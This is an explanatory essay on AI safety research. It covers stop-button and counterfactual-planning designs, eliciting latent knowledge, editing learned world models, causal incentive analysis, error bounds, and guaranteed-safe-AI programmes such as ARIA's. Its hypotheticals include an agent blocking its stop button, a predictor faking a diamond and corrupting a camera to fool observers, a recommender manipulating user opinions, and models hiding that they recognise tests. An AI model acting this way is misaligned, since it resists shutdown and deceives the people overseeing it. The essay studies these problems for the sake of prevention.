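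Byrnes and Holtman also had different kinds of AI in mind. Byrnes expects that people may build advanced AI by copying the brain's learning algorithms, while Holtman's diagrams apply only if the builders write the program that selects actions themselves. Byrnes also said he had found Holtman's earlier posts confusing, largely because he was thinking about the problem of new concepts when he read them.

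### The bitter lesson

Holtman told Byrnes that learning everything from scratch was partly a research fashion, and named Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) as its most extreme expression. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from 70 years of AI research that building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but later stalls progress and even holds it back. He says the breakthroughs come from search and learning, which keep improving as computers get cheaper.

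Sutton cites the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. He also cites Go, where the same happened about 20 years later, and speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. He concludes that people should build in only the methods for discovering such knowledge.

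In a December 2021 paper, Holtman suggests reading the essay as an implicit promise about what machine learning researchers will never have to do. His example is a company that wants an AI to choose profitable advertisements without breaking the law. Programmers could write the relevant laws as rules, such as a ban on showing gambling ads to minors, and use them to remove illegal ads before a predictive model picks the most profitable one left. Holtman expects a machine learning researcher to propose a project on translating laws into rules automatically instead, which would leave the company waiting for a solution to an open research problem.

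This may be right about researchers' motives, but it does not answer Sutton's historical evidence. A better answer is that the evidence is about performance. Holtman accepts that his modifications make an AI worse at maximizing its reward, so a lower score would not show that they had failed. Sutton's history still suggests that developers will be tempted to drop any structure that greatly reduces performance.

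The stop-button design should barely reduce the agent's performance while nobody is pressing the button, because it builds in hardly any knowledge of the world. The diagram specifies that time passes in steps, actions change states and rewards depend on states, and leaves the rest to search and learning. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks keep a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

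The criticism applies much more strongly to a hard-coded human model. Sutton warns specifically against building in simple ways of thinking about objects and multiple agents, because their real complexity is endless. Byrnes gave a similar reason for expecting a robot to outgrow its programmer's concepts.

### Written physics with learned corrections

Robotics and driving research supports Holtman's claim that mixed models are ordinary engineering. One common form is residual learning, in which people write the physics and a network learns the error that remains:

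predicted next state = written physics + learned correction.

The correction in the racing agent of *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) covers effects that are hard to put into equations, such as brief changes in tire behavior, variations in the road surface, and differences between commanded and actual steering.

*DynSSM* (2026), a model for autonomous racing, combines hand-coded vehicle dynamics with two learned parts. One uses a memory of recent driving to adjust the physical parameters within fixed bounds, and the other corrects the remaining error. The developers tested the model's predictions on data that included runs by a full-size autonomous Indy car. In simulated races, a planner completed a lap in up to 13.2% less time with DynSSM than with the best earlier models.

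A network that only sets parameters is easier to constrain than one that corrects the output. If a network estimates a car's tire stiffness, the written equations still determine how the car moves, but a network that can correct the output without limit can replace any prediction the equations make. According to *Physics-informed Deep Mixture-of-Koopmans Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2026), a paper on electric trucks, neural networks often predict better than physics-based models, and having them estimate parameters reduces the drift and poor generalization of purely learned models.

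Hand-written physics helps only if it is accurate enough. In *MoRE* (2026), real robots pushed a rigid box and arranged a soft toy sloth into a target pose. A planner with a learned model consistently got closer to the target than one with a hand-written rule that every point on an object moves with the robot's hand. That rule is false for a soft toy, so the result is evidence against crude rules, not hand-written physics in general.

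Two other systems are relevant to Byrnes's worry that a programmer would have to supply a node for everything. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a robot model that has one set of functions for each type of object and applies it to every object of that type. For each action the robot considers, the model builds a graph of which objects would affect which, so a push changes the forecast only for the blocks it would reach. A new block therefore needs no new programming, but a new type of object might.

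*EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the agent add mechanisms that its programmers left out. The agent starts with a physics engine, which simulates motion and contact. When predictions fail, it writes code for a possible missing mechanism, such as wind, heating water or glue that hardens over time. It then chooses experiments to test the idea and estimates the unknown quantities from noisy observations. In five simulated settings, it solved more tasks than each of the three alternatives, with fewer interactions. On a physical robot, it learned the force of the wind and the masses of dominoes well enough to complete a manipulation task.

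The new concepts in this system are readable code, unlike the unlabeled nodes that Byrnes imagined. But a robot can test wind and mass by pushing things, and no comparable experiment would settle whether something is a person. A good task score also doesn't show that the agent will keep using a built-in concept once it can write a better one.

Like other learned predictors, learned corrections can misattribute effects when the training data come from someone else's decisions. If a racing driver brakes after feeling a loss of grip that the sensors miss, the correction may attribute the effect of the lost grip to the brakes. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) extends a robot planning method to account for such hidden common causes.

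In counterfactual planning, a learned correction can also undo the designer's edit, a danger similar to the reinvented node. Suppose the hand-coded part of a factory model sets output at 10 paperclips a step while the machine runs and 0 after someone presses the stop button. A designer changes the 0 to 10 so that the planner will ignore the button. If the model keeps learning after this change, the recorded output is still 0 after every press, so the learned correction moves toward −10. The predicted output after a press returns to 0, and the planner again has an incentive to block the button.

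Holtman's design avoids this because the learning system fits L to the real world, and the program makes the alteration separately each time it builds a planning world. Designers of a robot with a learned correction could do the same by training the correction against the unaltered physics and editing only the copy that the planner uses.

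## Can the inside of a learned model be read and edited?

The stop button and the reward terminal work because the designer's changes are in program code outside the learned function L. Holtman also proposes changes to particular objects in the planning world, such as a wall or a weapon. To make such a change, the designer has to find the object in the model's state, edit it, and rely on L to predict the consequences.

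### A list of objects or a string of numbers

Holtman describes a white-box planning world whose starting state is a long list of physical objects. Each entry gives the estimated position, orientation and motion of an object, such as an apple, a paperclip or a transistor in the agent's computer. L applies a recognizable approximation of the laws of physics to this list. Before planning begins, a program can add an entry for a strong barrier around the computer. The planner then treats the computer as hard to reach, without anyone having to build a real barrier.

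The list also allows a better alarm, because the reward function can search each predicted state for objects that shouldn't be near the computer and subtract a penalty if it finds any. This backs up the real sensors, but it can still miss an intruder if misleading sensor readings cause the learning system to put objects in the wrong places.

Designers could also edit the people in the planning world. Giving them weapons or allies that real people lack would make the agent less willing to start a fight over resources. Holtman warns that this could backfire for the agent with the reward terminal, because the people in its planning world may already attack it for ignoring their instructions. Deleting some of the weapons that real people have suits that agent better, because it then makes no plans against those weapons. Holtman regards the stop button as an invisible weapon of this kind, though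 hiding it doesn't require a readable state.

In a black-box model, the state may be a string of numbers with no obvious meaning, from which designers can extract only predicted sensor readings. A safety system can use these readings to add up the predicted probabilities of an alarm between 50 and 500 steps ahead, and stop the agent if the total is too high. But the state has no entry for a barrier, and designers can't add a barrier to it without working out how the numbers represent objects.

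### Translating between two models

The same difficulty arises when designers define a goal in terms of one model and the agent later adopts another. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. De Blanc (2011) explained in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that changing the ontology can leave the goal undefined. Suppose an agent has to keep a room at a certain temperature, and its program defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, the program no longer determines which states are good.

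Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. Holtman does this for black-box models. De Blanc objects that people care about the world itself, and that an agent may manipulate a signal that only represents it.

The paper's alternative is to translate states from one model to the other. In its test, an agent believes that a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five places. A program searches for two maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. Translating a state, predicting the effect of a move and translating back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect without translating, and both models should predict the same sensor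 readings.

In the best of ten runs, the map matched the new right end to the old right end, which preserved the goal. The new middle place had no exact counterpart, and the map assigned it to the old second and third places with about equal probability.

A designer reads the new model in the old model's terms using a map from new to old, and edits it using a map from old to new. If the designer wants to put the agent in the second place in the old model, the best map puts it in the new model's second place with probability 0.715, its third place with probability 0.270 and its left end with probability 0.014. Translating the result back gives the old second place only 85% of the time. The method also becomes impractical for large models. Because it matches states through sensors and actions, it could not distinguish two objects that affected these in exactly the same way.

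### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, considers a learned model and the one in a person's head, whereas people wrote both models in the corridor example. The report describes a vault that contains a diamond and is filmed by a camera. A learned predictor takes recent video and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. A search then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. It could pick a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must represent the swap somewhere, but people watching the video can't see it.

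The report assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network. The human's network has a node for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there. The researchers want to train a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions about the predictor's state. A good reporter would be a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's node to match. A bad one would be a human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video.

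If people train the reporter only on scenes they can judge with confidence, both kinds of reporter give the same answers and so score the same. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

One proposed solution is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the scene truthfully. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others and concludes that nobody tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer and is penalized, while the direct translator gives the right one.

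The counterexample is a reporter that reasons as a much more thorough human would. It checks all 100 weaknesses, so its answers match every label the operator can produce. But suppose the AI later corrupts the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no human knows. The human network has no node for this fact, so the reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues then consider using AI assistants to teach people more and searching for the best model people could adopt. They find a counterexample to each. In the last counterexample, the most accurate model has no nodes for "diamond" or "robber". They use the term "ontology identification" for the problem of finding the parts of such a model that correspond to familiar things.

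The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes later proposals for detecting a human simulator, such as testing whether its internal activity helps predict what people will do. A direct translator must also represent some human concepts to answer in them, so the two might be hard to tell apart with this test.

Because these counterexamples only have to be possible, they show that the training methods come with no guarantee, but not how often training would produce a human simulator. Even a perfect direct translator would only let a designer read the predictor, not edit it. Many arrangements of the predictor's nodes mean "the diamond is in the vault", so a designer who wanted to write that into the predictor would have to choose one, then adjust everything connected to it, such as the guards' beliefs and the weight on the pedestal.

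### Boards, boxes and streets

Experiments on small networks show that researchers can sometimes find part of a learned model and change it. They usually start by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the activity contains information about that fact. Researchers then change the activity to test whether the network uses that information.

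In an early example from 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without ever giving it a picture of the board. Their probes could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they changed this activity to represent a flipped disc, the network's predictions largely shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

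Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that much simpler probes worked if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This is a small example of ontology identification. The players take turns, so the activity that stands for a black disc on one move stands for a white disc on the next. A designer who didn't know this could make the right edit on one move and the opposite edit on the next.

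*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The agent has no separate world model and learned from 250 million moves.

The researchers looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They recorded 3,000 games to train their probes and 1,000 more to test them. Each of the smallest probes had only 160 parameters and read the activity at one location in the network. These probes did far better than probes that received the board itself, so the network had already computed most of what is needed to predict its own moves. Reading the eight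 neighboring locations as well barely helped. The network therefore stores the plan for each square at the matching location, so a designer knows where to make an edit.

When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they form paths from boxes to targets. As the network computes, it extends many of these paths at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets. In one example, it replaced a short route that would not work with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also changed the network's activity to give it a different plan, and the agent carried out that plan.

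An edit to this plan directly changes what the agent will do. Counterfactual planning instead requires an edit that changes the situation and leaves the search to find the best response. To make the agent plan as if a square held a wall, a designer would have to change how the network represents the board. Beckmann and colleagues came closer to this when they changed the taxi's position inside their network.

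### Does the edit last for the whole plan?

The Othello test checked which moves the network predicted would be legal next, and the taxi test checked the final turn of a ride. But a planner may use an edited state to predict hundreds of steps, and the edit has to stay in effect for all of them.

A barrier in Holtman's list of objects would stay there from one step to the next, because the approximate physics in L moves an object only when something pushes it. An edit to a learned state may not last. The state may represent the same wall in several places, and if the designer changes only one of them, L may restore the original from the others. L may also infer the original from other things that the designer left unchanged. For example, if the designer deletes a weapon but the state still includes a guard reaching for it, L may predict that the guard fires.

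An edit that rarely fails at any one step can still be likely to fail during a long plan. Suppose an edit survives each predicted step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. It would look almost perfect in a test of one step, but its probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The search makes this worse because it looks for the plan with the highest score. If reaching the computer is valuable, that may be a plan in which the barrier disappears.

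Engineers could test for this by building the barrier in a simulator, recording the sensor readings and letting the learning system produce a state that contains the barrier. They would then edit the same barrier into a state without one. If the edit is correct, both states should lead to the same predicted readings for every sequence of actions the planner might try. This resembles the rule in the corridor example that each model should be able to simulate the other. But the test covers only the sequences the engineers try, so some of these should come from a planner searching for a way past the barrier.

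### Reading larger networks

A language model contains far more concepts than a Sokoban board. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers tried to list them. Single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, so in 2023 researchers began using smaller networks to find combinations of neurons that each stood for a single concept. By 2024 and 2025, this approach had proved disappointing. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results, and a combination labeled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text. An edit guided by such a label would change other things too.

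In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread the early evidence. The last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, had almost no interpretable neurons. Ordinary improvements to the network's design raised the share of interpretable neurons to 99–100% without changing its size or training data. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, calls this an important update but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved.

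Readable neurons would make a concept easier to find, but the concept could still be represented in more than one place. The four unconnected representations of being turned off that Byrnes imagined could all consist of readable neurons, and a designer could still find three of them and miss the fourth.

Other recent tools translate a network's activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns the activity into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used this method to find cases where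 the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and they checked these findings with other methods.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable to people, so the two copies could in principle come to use words with unusual meanings. This is a milder version of the problem with the human simulator, because a description can seem right to a reader but be an incorrect translation. In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models they tested.

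The J-lens, another of Anthropic's tools, reads concepts from a network's middle layers by averaging many measurements of how small changes in activity affect what follows. Some of these measurements are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that sorts the measurements into groups and mostly ignores the groups that give poor readings. In tests, this version was more reliable at finding the intermediate quantities that a model uses in its reasoning, though they present this as a preliminary result.

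These tools mainly help with reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system also suggests a way to edit, because it can turn a description back into activity, so someone could change a word in the description and convert the new text. Any detail the description left out would be lost. A cruder kind of edit already works in some cases. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* discusses one in which researchers subtracted a pattern from Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, which reduced its awareness of being tested. This changed something the model had inferred about its situation, which is close to what a designer of a planning world wants. But the researchers were studying the model's behavior in safety tests, and weakening its tendency to recognize a test is a much less precise edit than placing a barrier at a particular location.

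In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. The team changed direction partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

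Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* disagrees, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of the mechanisms inside networks. Which side is right matters more for editing than for monitoring, because a partial edit may have no effect. If an edit removes only half of a model's representations of a weapon, the planner can still use the rest. A monitor that detects half of all plans to tamper with a camera is still useful alongside other safeguards.

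### Learning a readable model from the start

Researchers could try to learn a model that people can read, instead of decoding a network. In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis (2025) proposes building a powerful world model with no agent attached. It would use a symbolic language such as Python and have a clear hierarchy, so that understanding it would be like studying a huge program and a new physics textbook. Ruthenis hopes to use it to find ways out of the danger from advanced AI, such as making people more intelligent.

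People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts, such as a body into organs and cells or a program into functions, and each step is simple once they know the previous ones. From this, Ruthenis infers that the world itself has this structure and that its shortest complete description would have it too, so a strong enough compression method should find it. If the method measures length in Python, it can still use a new, better language, but it has to define that language in Python first. A neural network would be a long definition because every parameter would add to the length. The shortest definition should instead be a chain of small steps that a person could follow.

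Ruthenis acknowledges that much of the plan is still missing. The theory of how to learn high-level concepts from low-level data is well developed, but recognizing a familiar concept in unfamiliar data still needs a formal definition, and there are only preliminary ideas for dividing raw data into suitable sets. Ruthenis optimistically estimates that the work will take three to five years.

A critic objected that the plan needs a revolution in program induction, the automatic discovery of programs that explain data. Ruthenis answered that a new approach can make an old problem easier. The critic pointed out that researchers in the field already use neural networks and hierarchies, and asked what Ruthenis would do differently. Ruthenis chose to answer in private. The objection is somewhat weaker now because coding agents write accurate models of unfamiliar games. But those games have small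 screens and fixed rules, so the agents' success doesn't show that the method would work for biology.

Another commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg which implies that powerful predictors must be complicated. Ruthenis accepts this but argues that something complicated can still be easy to navigate. For example, Wikipedia is too large for anyone to memorize, but people can find what they need in it. This seems a good answer for a designer who wants to look up one object, but a weaker one for a designer who has to be sure that no other part of the model will undo an edit.

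A short description can also have its causal arrows backwards. The two networks for the factory's halts and warning lamp each store three numbers, so compression alone gives no clear reason to prefer the correct one.

Another critic argued that a learner must want something in order to choose what to study, because it could collect endless facts, even about wrinkles in shirts. Ruthenis would have people choose the training data and the questions instead. A different critic warned that an accurate world model has to include the world's agents, and that a simulated agent might try to influence the people who run the model. Ruthenis's simplest remedy is to train on data without agents, such as physics or biology. That could be enough for designing a medical treatment, but a planner that works around people needs a model that predicts what they will do, including when they will press the planner's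 stop button.

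## How does the source of the model change what a safety analysis can show?

Designers who can't interpret a learned model can still rule out some incentives from the arrows in its causal graph. This works only if the agent plans with that graph, and the graph doesn't show how much harm a wrong prediction can do. Both limits depend on whether the model was hand-coded or learned.

### An incentive is a path

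Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyze causal influence diagrams with a single decision, which can stand for the choice of a whole policy. In one of their examples, a system chooses a series of posts to show a user, and its utility is the number of clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

- from the posts to the clicks and to the user's later opinions;
- from the later opinions to the clicks;
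- from the user's original opinions to the later ones, and to a model of the user that the system consults when it chooses posts.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is one of the ways the agent gains utility. This incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a path of arrows from the decision through the variable to the utility. One such path runs from the posts through the user's later opinions to the clicks, so the system may try to change what the user thinks. The system has no such incentive on the user's original opinions, which also affect the clicks, because no path leads to them from the posts.

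Some invented numbers illustrate what the definition measures. Suppose a user clicks on apolitical posts 40% of the time. At first they click on political posts only 30% of the time, but a series of these posts makes them angrier and raises the rate to 60%, so the system shows political posts. If the user saw the political posts but kept the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones, the rate would be 30% instead of 60%. The system therefore earns part of its utility by changing the user's opinions.

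To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that the user's later opinions no longer affect the utility. In the example, political posts score 30% and apolitical ones 40%, so the system shows apolitical posts.

This works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would click on. If designers train it on people who have already read many political posts, it will score political posts at 60%, and the system will show those posts. The user's opinions then change as a side effect, although the system gains nothing from the change. The path criterion does not cover side effects. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader "impact incentive" that covers them.

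### Sound and complete

Everitt and colleagues prove that their criterion is sound, meaning that if the diagram has no such path, the incentive cannot exist, whatever functions and probabilities the designer puts into the nodes. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that if there is a path, at least one choice of functions and probabilities creates the incentive. No other test of the graph alone could therefore rule out more incentives. But a path doesn't prove that a particular system has the incentive. For example, if the user clicked on political posts 60% of the time whatever their opinions, the system would gain nothing by changing those opinions.

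Soundness also explains why Holtman's guarantee for the reward terminal holds for any L. In that planning world, no path leads from the terminal's later signals to the reward. But a path to the reward does pass through the state that contains the stop button, so the graph alone cannot rule out an incentive to block the button.

### Whose diagram is it?

The theorem concerns policies that are optimal in the diagram's own model. Even if the diagram describes the environment correctly, the theorem applies only to an agent that plans with that model or acts exactly as such a planner would.

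A safety analysis can go wrong when its causal diagram is correct for the factory but does not describe how the agent plans. Suppose an engineer knows that halts light the warning lamp, and draws one arrow from the halt to the lamp and another from the halt to the factory's output. The agent can cover the lamp, but no path leads from the lamp to the output, so the engineer concludes that the agent has no incentive to cover it. If the agent learned the reversed network, in which the arrow runs from the lamp to the halt, its own model does contain such a path, and it covers the lamp.

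Observing an agent's actions and their results may not show which causal diagram is correct. In an example from Carey's thesis, an agent sets D to 0 or 1, and a second variable W copies it. In one diagram, the utility U is W + D. In the other, U is 2D, and there is no arrow from W to U. Because W always equals D, both diagrams give the same results for every policy, but the agent has an incentive to control W only in the first. To tell the diagrams apart, someone has to set W separately from D.

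Everitt and colleagues point out that causal relationships often follow from design choices about an agent and its objective. Designers can therefore often be sure of some arrows in a causal diagram. This applies to a planner whose program fixes where the reward comes from, but much less to a network that learned its own way of choosing actions.

Carey judges that causal diagrams have successfully organized research on problems that had seemed unrelated, such as systems that manipulate users' preferences and systems that tamper with their own training data. They have had less practical use. In one experiment, researchers reduced how much a recommender changed its users' preferences, but only in a toy model.

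Carey argues that to make a recommender ignore its influence on users, designers need either the system's own causal model of that influence or data on how preferences change without it. Carey adds that most leading systems in 2024 had no explicit causal model and that the user data can be expensive. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that a sufficiently robust agent must have learned a causal model, but Carey answers that real agents are not that robust and that their knowledge may be hard to access or modify. Tools for interpreting neural networks have improved since then, but editing the networks precisely remains difficult.

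The criterion also detects only whether an incentive is possible, but a safety decision may depend on how strong it is. In the paperclip example, the graph is the same whether pressing the stop button has a 1% or a 12% chance of causing an explosion, but the agent blocks the button at 12% and not at 1%. Measuring an incentive's strength can require counterfactuals, the third level of Pearl's hierarchy, such as how a user would react to one post if they held the opinions that a different post would have produced. Carey suggests adding independence assumptions or finding definitions that are easier to test.

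### How small errors add up

A result called the simulation lemma limits how far errors in L can distort the value of a plan. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and L's prediction is within ε of the truth for every state and action. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that L and the true function S assign to any event. If L gives a jam a 1.1% chance, the true chance is 1%, and they agree on everything else that could happen instead apart from the matching 0.1 points, the distance is 0.001. The predicted and true values of any fixed policy then differ by at most

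γε / (1 − γ)².

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the same bound in terms of a distance that is twice as large. The proof in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) adds up the one-step errors along the policy's path:

1. The future from any state is worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the maximum is 100.
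2. At worst, an error of ε moves that much probability from the worst possible future to the best. This changes the value by at most γε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001, that is 0.099.
3. The same error can occur at every step. The discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the total is at most 9.9 out of a possible 100.

An agent that compares plans can lose twice as much, because L's value estimate may be 9.9 too low for the best plan and 9.9 too high for a worse one.

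Real errors can come close to the limit. Suppose a factory earns a reward of 1 per step but has a 0.1% chance at each step of burning down for good, and L leaves out fires. The factory's value is 100 under L, while its true value is about 91. The error is modest because discounting gives little weight to later losses, yet the factory has a 63% chance of burning down within 1,000 steps. A model can therefore estimate reward accurately and still estimate accident risk poorly.

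With γ = 0.99, the bound exceeds 100 once ε is slightly above 1%, and is then no longer useful. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* explains that the formula can greatly overestimate the damage from larger errors because it ends up counting more than 100% of the probability as misplaced.

The lemma can quantify Holtman's requirement that L ≈ S. In the paperclip example, the factory makes up to 10 paperclips a step and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 900ε paperclips. In the planning world, letting people press the button is worth 100 and blocking them is worth 90. Errors in L can shift this comparison by at most 1,800ε, so the agent will allow the press if ε is below about 0.56%. If blocking is worth only one paperclip less than allowing the press, the limit falls to 0.056%. These limits are much stricter than the 11% and 1.1% chances of an imaginary explosion that would change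 the agent's choice, because they cover every possible error in L's predictions.

The calculation compares two versions of the altered planning world, one with L and one with S. It does not predict how many paperclips the real agent will make, because people may stop the agent.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Engineers usually measure a model's average error on recorded test data. That average doesn't bound the model's error on the actions a planner chooses, because the planner may choose actions that are rare in the data.

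Suppose L is exactly right in 9,999 of 10,000 test cases and completely wrong in one. Its average error is 0.0001, a tenth of the ε used above. The exception is an action that runs the wire feed backwards. L predicts the maximum reward at every later step, but the action breaks the machine for good. If the best ordinary plan is worth 50, the planner will run the feed backwards, because L predicts a value of 99 for a plan whose real value is 0.

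If L had instead wrongly predicted that a useful action would break the machine, the planner would only have missed an opportunity. A search for the highest score selects plans that the model overvalues. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it can happen even when the errors are small. If 1,000 plans are each worth 50, and L's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate will be about 66 on average.

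An average error can give a bound if engineers take it over the right cases. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model. This suggests a test in which engineers run the chosen plan inside L, collect the situations it passes through, recreate them on a test machine and compare the results. If they correct L, the planner may choose a different plan, which they also have to test. Off-policy tests are still necessary, because the comparison between plans also depends on actions the agent rejects.

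Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter outside L, through the agent's observations, memory, plan evaluation or plan execution, and later updates can preserve them. For example, an accurate L will still give a bad forecast if the agent starts from a wrong estimate of where people are standing.

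### Guarantees relative to a model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of high-risk AI provide quantitative guarantees instead of relying only on tests. The approach has a world model, a safety specification that defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. Without a world model, the verifier could check a system's outputs, such as the commands it sends to a machine, but not what those commands would do to the people nearby.

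The paper compares this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory, but a planner differs from a bridge because it in effect searches for any case its engineers forgot.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

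- Level 0 has no explicit world model.
- Level 1 uses a trained black-box simulator. Dreamer 4's learned version of Minecraft would fit here.
- Level 2 uses a learned system that generates causal models. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists already accept.
- Level 3 uses causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 uses models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics.
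- Level 5 needs no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The paper puts hand-built models at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. The cancer network that two doctors helped to build would reach Level 3 at most, since nobody derived its probabilities from physics. Even a perfect model of physics would be incomplete because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells.

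*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. The paper cites work on learning such simplifications with a measurable error, so engineers could use an estimate in place of an unknown ε.

### Can anyone model the real world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a model can include its own uncertainty, in answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. If a plan provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the plan should succeed in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 37%. A 99% guarantee would need ε to be about 1 in 100,000. A low average error on other data is again not enough, because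 the limit on ε has to hold for the steps the chosen plan takes.

They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good reply to the claim that accurate prediction is impossible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, in a form that nobody can audit. A verifier needs to know which part of the model represents a person or a diamond, and translating the model into those terms is an unsolved problem.

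Their last reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. That is true of a model people can read, but a black-box simulator leaves most of its assumptions hidden.

A model doesn't have to predict everything to support a safety proof. Engineers can prove that an encryption protocol is secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will write. For human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing the possible behaviors without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to cover every one. For a stop button, the verifier could check that the machine halts no matter when someone presses it.

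This caution may rule out every useful plan if the list of behaviors includes a worker deliberately climbing into the machine. If the model cannot distinguish safe software from software with an unknown flaw, the analysis would have to reject both. The approach therefore looks most promising for narrow specifications, such as a rule that the agent must never write to a particular part of memory. It is much harder to apply to a rule that the agent must never harm anyone.

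### What ARIA's programme did

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme, around these ideas. Its funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one of these applications, which would coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

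ARIA cancelled the planned machine-learning work in November 2025. In the agency's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for the work went to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs.

ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity, though existing projects continued. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The original plan would have required this kind of slow modeling work in many fields.

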